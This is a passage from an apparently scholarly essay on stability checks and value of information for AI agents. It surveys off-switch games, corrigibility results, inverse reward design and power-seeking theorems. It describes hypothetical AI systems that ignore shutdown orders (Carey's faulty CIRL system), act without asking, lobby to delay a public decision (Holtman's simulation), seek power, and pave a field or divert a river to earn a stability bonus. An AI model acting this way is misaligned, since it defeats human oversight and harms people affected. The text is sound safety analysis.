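With p = 20 per cent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of joint mistakes from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving p while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent. In the experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by a similar amount, but joint mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method of reading the models' verdicts and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

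Weak models can also make a majority vote less accurate. The mixture of six leading and five small models in the table was equivalent to the largest number of independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. In a stability check, a weak model can instead make the agent abstain needlessly, because a single objection is enough to stop it from acting.

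Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, this check misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

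To catch mistakes of that kind, somebody has to compare the models with what happened. At the reservoir, last April's measured inflow could reveal the missing snow in all 1,000 copies.

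## Does a stability check undervalue waiting and asking?

A stability check gives the agent no reason to spend time looking up last April's inflow. For each model, the check finds the best action for an agent that knows that model is true. Such an agent has nothing left to learn, so the check counts reading records, waiting for news and asking a person as wasted time.

### A sign outside a corridor

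A robot stands outside a corridor that ends in two doors. If it goes in, it must open one of them. The right door is worth 10 and the wrong one −100. A sign outside shows which door is right, and reading it subtracts 1 from the robot's payoff. The robot can also stay outside, which is worth 0. It has two world models, which differ only in which door is right.

If the left door is correct, the robot does best to go straight in and open it, for a score of 10. Reading the sign first would give 9. The same holds if the right-hand door is correct. Entering is therefore the best first step in both models, so it passes the stability check.

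| First step | Model 1 (left door) | Model 2 (right door) | Robot doesn't know which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 10 | 10 | −45 |
| Read the sign | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |

But the robot doesn't know which model is true. If both are equally likely, entering and opening either door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, while reading the sign is worth 9 for certain. Entering passes the stability check even though it is the worst of the three first steps.

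The robot meets all four premises that were supposed to make a stable action at least as good as doing nothing. Its models include the true world, it has checked both models, its objective is right, and staying outside was one of the options. The proof fails because it treats U(a, m) as what the agent actually gets from action a when m is true. But the 10 for entering is what the robot would get if it also chose the right door, which it can do reliably only if it knows which model is true.

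A robot that has some idea which door is right should usually still read the sign. If it thinks the left door is right with probability p, entering and opening that door is worth 110p − 100. This exceeds 9, the value of reading the sign first, only if p is above 109/110, so the robot should skip the sign only when it is at least 99.1 per cent sure.

### First steps and whole plans

A whole plan also specifies every later action, depending on what the agent has observed by then. "Enter and open the left door" is a whole plan, worth 10 in one model and −100 in the other. "Read the sign, then open the door it names" is worth 9 in both. No whole plan is optimal in both models, so a check on whole plans would make the robot abstain.

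When a whole plan does pass, the agent loses nothing by ignoring further information. Let V(p, m) be the value of plan p in model m, and suppose p is optimal in every model. Then any other plan q that the agent could carry out, including one that starts by reading or asking, satisfies

V(q, m) ≤ V(p, m) for every m in M.

The inequality still holds after averaging over the models, whatever their probabilities, so q can't be better than p. The argument requires each plan's instructions to depend only on what the agent will have observed, which rules out a plan like "Enter and open whichever door is right".

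A first step and a basis are both incomplete plans, since the first step leaves the later actions open and the basis leaves the amounts open. The analyst fills these gaps separately for each model, using knowledge that the agent won't have in time.

### Wallace's objection

Operations researchers debated this question long before anyone applied it to AI agents. In 2000, Wallace criticized the customary advice that a plan is fairly safe if its basis stays optimal over a large region, and concluded that this kind of stability has little to do with optimality when the parameters are uncertain.

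A single basis can be optimal for every possible demand and still produce no plan that works for all of them. For example, suppose a power company must match demand exactly, and tomorrow's demand will be 80, 100 or 120 units. The company must schedule its coal plant today, at a cost of 1 per unit, but can run a gas plant at short notice at a cost of 3 per unit. If it knew the demand, it would use only coal, so the basis "coal and no gas" is optimal in all three cases. That basis gives three plans, with 80, 100 or 120 units of coal, and each fails at the other two demands. The cheapest plan that always works is to schedule 80 units of coal and make up the rest with gas. Gas is useful only because the company must schedule coal before it knows the demand, so no plan that is optimal for a known demand will include it.

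The same kind of analysis overlooks flexible designs. Suppose a city will need either offices or flats, with equal probability. A building designed for one use earns 1 if the city needs that use and 0 otherwise, or 0.5 on average. A building that suits both uses costs more, so it earns only 0.6, whichever the city needs. That is still the better average, but if the developer knew what the city would need, a building designed for that use would earn 0.4 more than the flexible one.

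The usual fallback also fails in the building example. By the custom Wallace describes, an analyst who finds that the region is small should test the other solutions that parametric analysis produces. Here those would be the office building and the block of flats. The flexible building, which is the best choice, isn't among them because it isn't optimal for any future known in advance.

Higle and Wallace later worked through an example about a furniture company. A desk sells for $17.60 more than it costs to make, and a table for $12.20 more. A chair costs $10.60 to make and sells for $10. Demand can be low (50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs), medium (150, 110 and 225) or high (250, 250 and 500), with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. Sensitivity analysis shows that the company should make as many desks and tables as it can sell and no chairs, whatever the demand.

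On average, customers want 150 desks and 125 tables. The linear program for that demand gives a profit of $4,165. But if the company makes that much furniture and demand turns out to be low, it loses $6,035. Its average profit over the three cases is only $865.

| What the company does | Profit, low demand | Profit, middling demand | Profit, high demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the best plan for average demand | −6,035 | 3,565 | 4,165 | 865 |
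| Makes the best fixed plan (50 desks, 110 tables) | −1,378 | 2,222 | 2,222 | 1,142 |
| Buys wood and labour now, decides what to make once it knows demand | −650 | 2,750 | 2,750 | 1,730 |
| Learns the demand before buying anything | 1,124 | 3,982 | 7,450 | 4,165 |

Making no chairs is right whenever demand is known, but wrong for a company that must buy its materials before it learns the demand. In the third row, such a company makes 200 chairs if demand is low. It has already paid for the wood and labour by then, so each chair recovers $10 that would otherwise be lost. Because it can fall back on chairs, the company can also afford to buy enough for 80 desks instead of 50.

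Higle and Wallace attribute the failure to sensitivity analysis being unable to represent a response to information. They consider it suitable when all the uncertainty will be resolved before anyone has to decide anything, which isn't the case for an agent that has to act now.

### The same mistake in robot planning

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent gets only clues about the state it is in. It keeps a belief b(s), the probability of each state s given the clues so far. Finding the best policy is intractable in the worst case, so planners use shortcuts. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced one called QMDP. It first computes the action values Q(s, a) as if the agent could always see the state, and then picks the action with the highest average,

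Σ b(s) Q(s, a).

As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after one step. For the robot outside the corridor, entering scores an average of 10 and reading scores 9, so the robot enters. Once inside, it knows no more than before. Unlike a stability check, QMDP uses probabilities, but it applies them to values that already assume the state is known.

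QMDP can choose to gather information, but for a bad reason, because it assumes that uncertainty will vanish after any step at all. Textbook discussions sometimes oversimplify this fault. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) describes an agent facing two doors with a tiger behind one of them, and says that planners of this kind never listen for the tiger. But by the paper's own formula, listening scores 99 and opening either door scores 50, so the agent would listen. If it could stare at a blank wall for free, that would score 100, and it might stare at the wall forever.

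Their other example is more convincing. A drone has to photograph a car that is in one of nine squares. It can climb to see all of them at once, but climbing uses energy and earns no reward. If the drone knew where the car was, it would never climb, so a planner that reasons from known states sends it to search square by square.

Arora and colleagues also suggest that a designer can, without solving the whole problem, look for actions that yield observations but are not optimal in any known state. Reading the sign outside the corridor is one such action, and asking a person is another. If the agent has actions like these, a stability check on its next step can be badly misleading.

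### What perfect information is worth

The value of perfect information is the amount by which an agent expects to do better if it learns which model is true before choosing:

VPI = E[max over a of U(a, m)] − max over a of E[U(a, m)],

where E is the average over the models. The first term lets the agent choose separately in each model. The second makes it choose once for all of them. This is the same quantity as the regret that ignorance makes unavoidable.

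VPI can't be negative, because an agent that learns the true model could ignore it and choose as before. If the decision is stable, some action a* is optimal in every model, so both terms equal E[U(a*, m)] and VPI is zero.

In the corridor, the robot's options without the sign are the left door, the right door and staying outside. The best of these is staying outside, which gets 0, while perfect information would get it 10. The information is therefore worth 10, so it is well worth giving up 1 to get it. If we put the values of first steps into the formula instead, entering gets 10 in both models and VPI is 10 − 10 = 0. For the furniture company, learning the demand before buying materials is worth $4,165 − $1,730 = $2,435, even though the basis never changes.

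Real information is seldom perfect, but a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967 also covers partial information. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the theorem's conditions. The information must be free and must not change the agent's options or goals. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Under these conditions, the agent can't expect to do worse by learning something before it decides.

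So a stability check on complete decisions has a respectable justification, because when it passes, the agent's own models imply that no information is worth waiting for. But that justification depends on the models. At the reservoir, keeping the water is best in all 1,000 copies of the model that ignores snow, so by the agent's calculation, calling a weather station in the mountains is worth nothing. The calculation is correct for those 1,000 copies, but it includes no other possibilities.

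### Would the agent let a person stop it?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the case where the source of information is a person who can switch the agent off. A robot that wants whatever is best for the person is considering an action. The action's value to the person is U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative.

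By waiting, the robot gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. What it gains compared with deciding alone is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which is the value of perfect information for a choice between acting and switching off.

Suppose the action is worth 2, 1 or −1 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 2/3 on average. If the robot waits, the person blocks the action when it is worth −1, so waiting is worth (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, a gain of 1/3. Now suppose the action is worth 2, 1 or 0.5. The person would allow it in every case, so the gain from waiting is zero.

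Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good. The result is often quoted as a reason to make AI systems uncertain about what people want. It is awkward for a stability check, because the gain disappears when acting beats switching off in every model, which is exactly when the check would let the robot act.

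If the models are right, this does no harm, since the person would have agreed anyway. But suppose all three models leave out the same side effect, and the action is really worth −10, so the person would have refused. The robot still expects to gain nothing by asking, so the prospect of even a slight delay would make it act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn designers that an agent that is overconfident in its evaluations "will be difficult to correct".

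Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a case where a single programming error has this effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, the system learns what a person values from what the person does. Carey's system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the system computes 2 or 54. The risky action then looks better than the safe one for both values of θ. An order to stop gives the system information only about θ, which no longer affects its choice, so it ignores the order.

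This happens with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, with a loss of 50 each time. The average loss is 2.5, which is more than the system can gain from all the other cases together. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. A stability check over the two values of θ wouldn't help either, since the faulty system passes it.

### People who make mistakes

The result about waiting also assumes that the person always chooses correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They therefore also consider a person who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. This person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person allows an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time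 and an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which the robot stops deferring to such a person. If its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When μ = 1.5 and β = 1, a robot with σ = 2 waits because the limit is 2, while a robot with σ = 1 acts because the limit is only 0.5. The first robot estimates a 23 per cent chance that the action is harmful, and the second estimates 7 per cent. A robot that takes σ from the spread of its own models will underestimate σ if those models share errors. Because the limit depends on the square of σ, halving the spread cuts the limit to a quarter.

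Neth shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make asking worse than acting. In the example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. It believes the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90 to the user, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers truthfully. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, because the user lies or the assistant mishears, for instance, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking without asking is therefore better once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

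Neth points out that deferring is different from learning, because an assistant that defers must obey the answer, whereas one that only learns can still choose what to do after hearing it. The assistant that only learns can't lose by asking, so Good's theorem still holds. But it doesn't gain either, because with ε at 2 per cent, the booking is still worth about 2.8 on average after a "no", and the assistant would book the hotel anyway.

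One might reply that an assistant with good reason to be confident should overrule a garbled "no". Neth accepts this if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But making an assistant uncertain about what people want was supposed to spare designers from having to get everything right in advance. If the assistant's deference depends on its starting probabilities, designers have to get those right instead.

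Neth adds that cautious decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can lead an agent to avoid evidence, because the evidence might mislead it. A designer who switches from average to worst-case values to make an agent safer could therefore weaken its reason to ask.

The person may also lack information that the agent has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, an assistant has written a program to delete some files. The program is meant for either an old operating system or a new one. Only the assistant knows which, and only the user knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations of program and system are equally likely.

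| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks and the user has to answer without knowing which program it is, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old-system program without asking and asks only about the other, the average rises to 1.75, because running the old-system program never loses more than 1. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off with an assistant that sometimes doesn't ask.

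The example depends on the assistant not being able to tell the user which program it has written. If it could, the user would approve only the matching combinations, always asking would be worth 2, and the assistant would have no reason to act alone. Garber and colleagues prove in general that an assistant has no reason to act alone if it can pass on everything it has observed. They also show that giving the user more information, but not all of it, can make the assistant ask less often.

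The article *Updated deference* argues that an agent that defers in order to learn will eventually have learned all it can, and will then have no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can act on its better knowledge later. *Updated deference is not a strong argument* disputes that this should count heavily against the approach, but allows that the approach may have other difficulties that nobody can resolve. An agent whose models share a flaw already has this problem, because it believes that it has nothing important to learn.

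### Making the agent ask anyway

One remedy is to leave some probability for the models being wrong together. If the robot whose models put the action at 2, 1 or 0.5 reserves a 5 per cent chance that they all omit something that makes the action worth −20, acting at once is worth about 0.1 and asking about 1.1. A small reserve is enough to make asking worthwhile, provided that the person would notice what the models leave out. But the 5 per cent and the −20 can't come from the models, so somebody has to choose them, perhaps from a record of how often such models have failed before.

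Another remedy is to require consultation whatever the agent computes. Having the agent ask only when its plausible models disagree doesn't help here, because the models agree. In Carey's example, hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown order lets the person achieve an average of 0.9 instead of a loss. The person orders the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 if the system works properly and 0 if it is faulty. The remedy fails if the system can take a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work, because the faulty system expects to gain by taking it. Carey would like a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove or avoid it.

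Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to supply that incentive by ranking the agent's goals. Deferring to the person comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Each goal has a numerical weight, and the value of the task is capped. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. The agent therefore waits even if asking is pointless under every one of its models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

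Nayebi proves that the agent's obedience doesn't depend on how rational the person is. This is a strength if the agent's models are bad, but a weakness if the person has poor judgement, because an agent built this way would also wait for the toddler. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the conditions for accepting correction and still do more harm than good on average, and that an agent can do good on average without meeting them. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches the agent off whenever the person's own information favours doing so, and that being switched off isn't harmful on average.

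The rule also takes up people's time. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results about the off-switch game hold only if asking for feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. In the game with values of 2, 1 and −1, an agent that accounts for this reduction stops asking once it exceeds 1/3 per question. An agent that must always ask would continue, and a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests. A designer could require approval only for actions that might do serious or permanent damage, but the agent would then have to recognise those actions reliably using the same models.

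## What if the objective is wrong rather than the model?

The agent that deletes irreplaceable files would delete them even if its models were perfect, because its objective doesn't count their loss. Checking the models more thoroughly can't prevent this kind of harm.

### A harm that the objective doesn't count

On the farm, the best plan is 3 hectares of wheat and 1 of potatoes. Suppose potatoes need a pesticide that washes into a stream, and each hectare of potatoes does k thousand dollars of damage to a fishery there. The objective is still the profit, 3x + 4y, which omits the damage ky.

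Whether the plan is optimal depends only on its amounts and its reduced costs. None of these numbers depends on k, so the plan is optimal for every value of k, and its stability region in that direction is infinite.

| Damage per hectare, k | Best plan by profit alone | Profit minus damage | Best plan if damage counts | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 13 | (3, 1) | 13 |
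| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 12.5 | (3, 1) | 12.5 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 11 | (4, 0) | 12 |
| 20 | (3, 1) | −7 | (4, 0) | 12 |
| 100 | (3, 1) | −87 | (4, 0) | 12 |

If the objective included the damage, it would be 3x + (4 − k)y. The reduced cost of unused labour would fall from 0.5 to (1 − k)/2, and the best plan would switch to all wheat once k exceeded 1. The switch would lower the farmer's profit by only $1,000.

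The same holds for any objective. If U(a, m) doesn't depend on some feature of the world, varying that feature can't change which action has the highest U. This is harmless for features that don't matter, such as the colour of a door, but the same thing happens with a harm that the designer forgot. An analyst who used the check to decide what to investigate would put the fishery last, because learning k could never change the plan.

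A pollution fine or a harm bound would bring k into the calculation. If the damage may not exceed 10 thousand dollars, the constraint is ky ≤ 10. For k = 20, the best plan is 3.5 hectares of wheat and half a hectare of potatoes, for a profit of 12.5. But somebody has to know about the stream to write the constraint.

### Varying the objective too

An obvious fix is to add altered objectives to the perturbation set. In the farm example, this can work by luck. Lowering the potatoes' profit below 3 has the same effect on the plan as damage above 1, so an analyst who varied both profits by 30 per cent would see the plan change. But damage of 20 is equivalent to a potato profit of −16, which nobody studying potato prices would consider.

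Some harms are not represented by any of the existing coefficients. Suppose the farmer can store the pesticide in a shed or, slightly more cheaply, beside the stream. Storing it beside the stream then scores best for every combination of crop profits.

An agent that tested its actions against every possible objective would always abstain. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two actions in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so neither action could pass. A useful set of objectives has to include what people actually want but exclude enough others that the agent can sometimes act.

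*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the objective a designer writes down as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, a designer, Alice, tests a robot on maps with dirt and grass, and writes a reward that makes it behave well there. Later the robot meets lava. Any reward for lava, good or bad, would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so the reward she wrote gives no information about whether she would want the robot to avoid lava.

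In symbols, let w be the objective Alice really has in mind and w̃ the one she writes. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w) is proportional to exp(β × V),

where V is how good, judged by w, the robot's behaviour is when it follows w̃ in the environment Alice had in mind. A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w.

The robot draws a sample of plausible objectives and takes the route with the highest worst-case score across them. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes 4 steps, 2 of them over lava, and a long route takes 8 steps over dirt. If lava doesn't affect the score, the short route scores 6 and the long one 2. If each lava square could be worth anything from −10 to 10, the short route could score as little as −14, so the robot takes the long route. Averaging over the plausible objectives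 would still favor the short route, because the average value of lava is zero.

In simulations on small maps, this method made the robot much less likely to enter lava than following the written reward literally. It worked both when the robot could distinguish lava from other terrain and when it had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no category for lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The labels are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings, which made it harder to work out how uncertain the objective was.

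Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If a robot can either do nothing, which scores zero under every objective, or take one action, it will act only if the action scores above zero under every sampled objective. In this case, the rule amounts to a stability check over objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reference point is usually arbitrary, and they got the best results by comparing routes with the robot's behaviour in training.

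If one of the sampled objectives is right, an action that passes such a check is no worse than doing nothing. The designer no longer has to write an objective that counts every harm, but the set must include one that does. Coverage is therefore necessary for objectives as well as models.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe several limits of their method. It considers only rewards that are weighted sums of what the robot observes. If the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no such sum would single out lava. The method also assumes that the designer makes a simple kind of random mistake, but real designers may make systematic ones. Finally, the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even valuable things such as a giant pot of gold, so they expect it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

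Another weakness is that the method assumes the designer did well in the original environment. Suppose the farm's designer could choose only between two objectives, profit alone and profit minus damage, and tested them on a farm beside a stream with k = 20. Measured by the true objective, using profit alone leads to a score of −7, and using profit minus damage leads to 12. With β = 1, the probability of writing down profit alone would be about 6 in a billion for a designer who cared about the fishery and 73 per cent for one who didn't. If the designer wrote down profit alone, the method would therefore imply that they don't mind the pollution. If the test farm had no stream, the written objective would be no evidence either way. The method can therefore protect against harms that were absent during testing, but it treats a harm that was present and overlooked as intended.

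### Actions that suit almost any goal

Even a good set of objectives may fail to expose a harmful action if the action serves nearly all of them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals, which is known as instrumental convergence. The usual examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. An agent that makes coffee and an agent that proves theorems both do better if nobody switches them off, so a test that varies the objective would tend to favor avoiding shutdown.

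Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fixed the states and transitions of a Markov decision process, assigned a reward to each state, and considered every way of rearranging those rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

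"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, most reward functions favour an action that leaves the agent more options, meaning that the action's possible futures include a relabelled copy of the alternative's. The paper defines power as the average value an agent could achieve across many reward functions, so more options also tend to mean more power. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time, it shows that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state with no way out.

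A simple case gives a number. Suppose shutdown leads to one end state, while staying on lets the agent choose any of n others, and only the end state matters. If the best of the n + 1 end states is equally likely to be any of them, shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1). Staying on is therefore optimal with probability

n/(n + 1).

The share of objectives that favour staying on is 50 per cent for n = 1, 90 per cent for n = 9 and 99 per cent for n = 99. A strict check over all these objectives would not approve staying on, because one in n + 1 still favours shutdown. But if a tester drew 20 objectives at random and required at least 19 to favour staying on, it would pass 39 per cent of the time for n = 9 and 98 per cent for n = 99.

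Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, where the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and four of them favour survival.

Their theorem applies when rearranging the inputs of a decision procedure can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each input that leads to death has n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two such inputs share any of them, then at least n times as many inputs lead to survival as to death. The theorem covers some agents that learn by trial and error, but not an agent that always takes the same action. They point out that a learning algorithm too weak to leave the first room of a game can't be redirected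 to anything outside that room. They speculate that better algorithms will be easier to redirect, and so more prone to seek power.

### Fixed worlds and changing goals

These theorems vary the objective and keep the dynamics known and fixed, whereas a stability check on world models fixes the objective and varies the dynamics. The theorems therefore don't show that avoiding shutdown is stable when the world model changes, and can only suggest it by analogy. For example, an agent whose objective makes shutdown the best end state may choose shutdown in every model, however many other end states there are.

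Some changes to the objective are exactly equivalent to changes in the model, though the resulting models are unusual. Swapping the rewards of two end states has the same effect as keeping the rewards and swapping the routes that lead to those states. But a perturbation set built this way would include models in which the off switch leaves the agent running and some unrelated action turns it off. Most perturbation sets contain much smaller changes to probabilities and amounts. The theorem by Gunter and colleagues covers small changes to the dynamics, and under its conditions the agent remains willing to shut down.

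*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) reports a simulation that varied both the world and the objective. An agent with perfect foresight runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build 10 cars, or build 9 and lobby. Petrol cars earn 2 each until the public presses a button to end their production, and −2 after that. Electric cars always earn 1. Lobbying once gives up a petrol car worth 2, but each step of delay before the button press gains 10, so lobbying for a delay is well worthwhile.

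Holtman first changed how strongly lobbying affects the date. The agent lobbied for a delay at all 15 positive strengths simulated, from 0.1 to 5 steps per act. Holtman then changed the reward for electric cars built after the button press. With a reward of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, the agent lobbied for a delay. At 2 it didn't lobby, and at 2.5 and above it lobbied for an earlier press. In this example, the agent worked against the people's decision under every change to the world model in which lobbying had any effect, but not under every change to the objective.

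A check on single actions could still have stopped the agent because its first action was unstable. It began by lobbying at some strengths and by building cars at others. But the agent would have passed a check on its general strategy, "delay the button".

### Do the theorems predict what agents will do?

Gallow's main criticism is that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because trying takes up much of a person's life and usually fails. Gallow therefore asks which actions an agent with randomly chosen desires would take.

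In a choice between two actions with fixed consequences, Gallow finds that each is equally likely to be better. This is compatible with n/(n + 1), which applies when an agent that stays on can later choose among n end states. The advantage of staying on comes entirely from that later choice. If the agent instead ended up in one of the n end states at random, staying on would be better than shutdown only half the time, however large n is.

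Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires, and having more choices later. The second is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

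Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. The example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland. In the simple case, if shutdown becomes a choice among m harmless end states, the probability that staying on is best falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + m). With n = 9 and m = 81, it is 10 per cent. If a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

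Thorstad also objects that real agents don't get their goals at random. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck, and having more crimes to choose from wouldn't make that person more likely to commit one. Training may likewise make some goals far more probable than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

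Later work brings the theory somewhat closer to trained agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent whose learned goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also notes that Turner has since argued that trained agents don't necessarily pursue reward, which is a reason to be careful when applying theorems about optimal agents to trained ones.

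Thorstad's objection about goals seems to me the strongest of these, because the answers from both n/(n + 1) and Dreamland depend on a way of counting that nobody has connected to how agents acquire their goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. Tarsney describes each option by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it makes available. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option with more lotteries. If that option's set extends the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to get it.

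Survival usually fits this description if an agent that survives can still do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened without it. Surviving would then pass even a strict check over all objectives, except those that value every outcome equally. Gallow's result about one-off decisions doesn't rule this out, because surviving is only a first step and the later steps can differ from one objective to another.

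Tarsney accepts that such clear cases are rare, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Without information about an agent's goals, we often can't rank its options by power. The prediction is more useful for an agent that has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

Many harmless actions are also useful for a wide range of objectives. A farmer with a working pump can do everything that a farmer with a broken one can, and more, so nearly every objective favours keeping the pump working. Tarsney's argument applies equally to gathering free information, and Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents tend to avoid smashing a vase because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Repairing a pump and disabling an off switch could therefore both pass a check over objectives. To tell them apart, the designer needs to measure how each affects other people.

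### Rewarding an agent for being stable

A stability check could also change an agent's objective. Suppose an agent waters a field for 50 weeks. In 20 of those weeks, its models give different rain forecasts and so different decisions about watering. In the other 30, its decision is stable. The designer adds a bonus of s points for each stable decision. If the agent paves over the field, it has only one option each week, which is optimal in every model, so it collects the bonus 50 times instead of 30. If the crop is worth 100 points, paving scores higher once 20s exceeds 100, or s exceeds 5.

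Controlling the surroundings can have the same effect. If the agent diverts a river to the field, its models agree about what to do because rain no longer matters, but the neighbours lose their water.

The incentive can arise without a bonus. If the agent has to abstain whenever its models disagree, and each abstention loses 3 points of crop, it would give up as much as 60 points to prevent all 20 abstentions. It might use them to get a better weather forecast, which is harmless, or to divert the river. Designers could also accidentally create the pressure by testing many agents and deploying the one that passes most often. That might favour an agent that ignores its models and always does the same thing.

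This reasoning shows that the incentive is possible, but not how often it would matter. The power-seeking theorems give little support to the claim about irreversible actions, because they suggest that most objectives favour keeping options open. The bonus for stability would have to be large enough to overcome that tendency. The bias Gallow describes, towards leaving less to chance, fits the worry about control better, but it concerns agents with random desires rather than agents selected for stability.

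Some indirect evidence comes from SatisfIA, a research project on agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. In one example, an agent aims to have 14 apples after a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The researchers tried two simple measures meant to discourage extreme actions. Minimising the first made the agent harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. Minimising the second made it do nothing for four days, so it then needed to harvest the maximum on the last two. Minimising their sum still made the agent harvest six apples on the first day.

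Neither measure is a stability check, and the example is small enough to work out by hand, but it shows how an agent that minimises a plausible safety measure can produce the behaviour the measure was meant to prevent. The researchers advise against strictly optimising any such measure and prefer an agent that chooses partly at random, favouring actions that look safer. For the agent in the field, a simpler precaution is to leave stability out of its reward and require a person's approval before it paves anything or moves a river.

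## What do perturbation tests on AI agents show?

Researchers have measured the stability of AI agents' behavior in many ways, but they have seldom checked whether more stable decisions are safer. A tester can repeat the same task, reword the instructions, add noise to what the agent observes, or alter the predictions of its world model. Only the last changes the world model directly. The others show how much a decision depends on chance, wording or the quality of the agent's information.

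### Running the same task again

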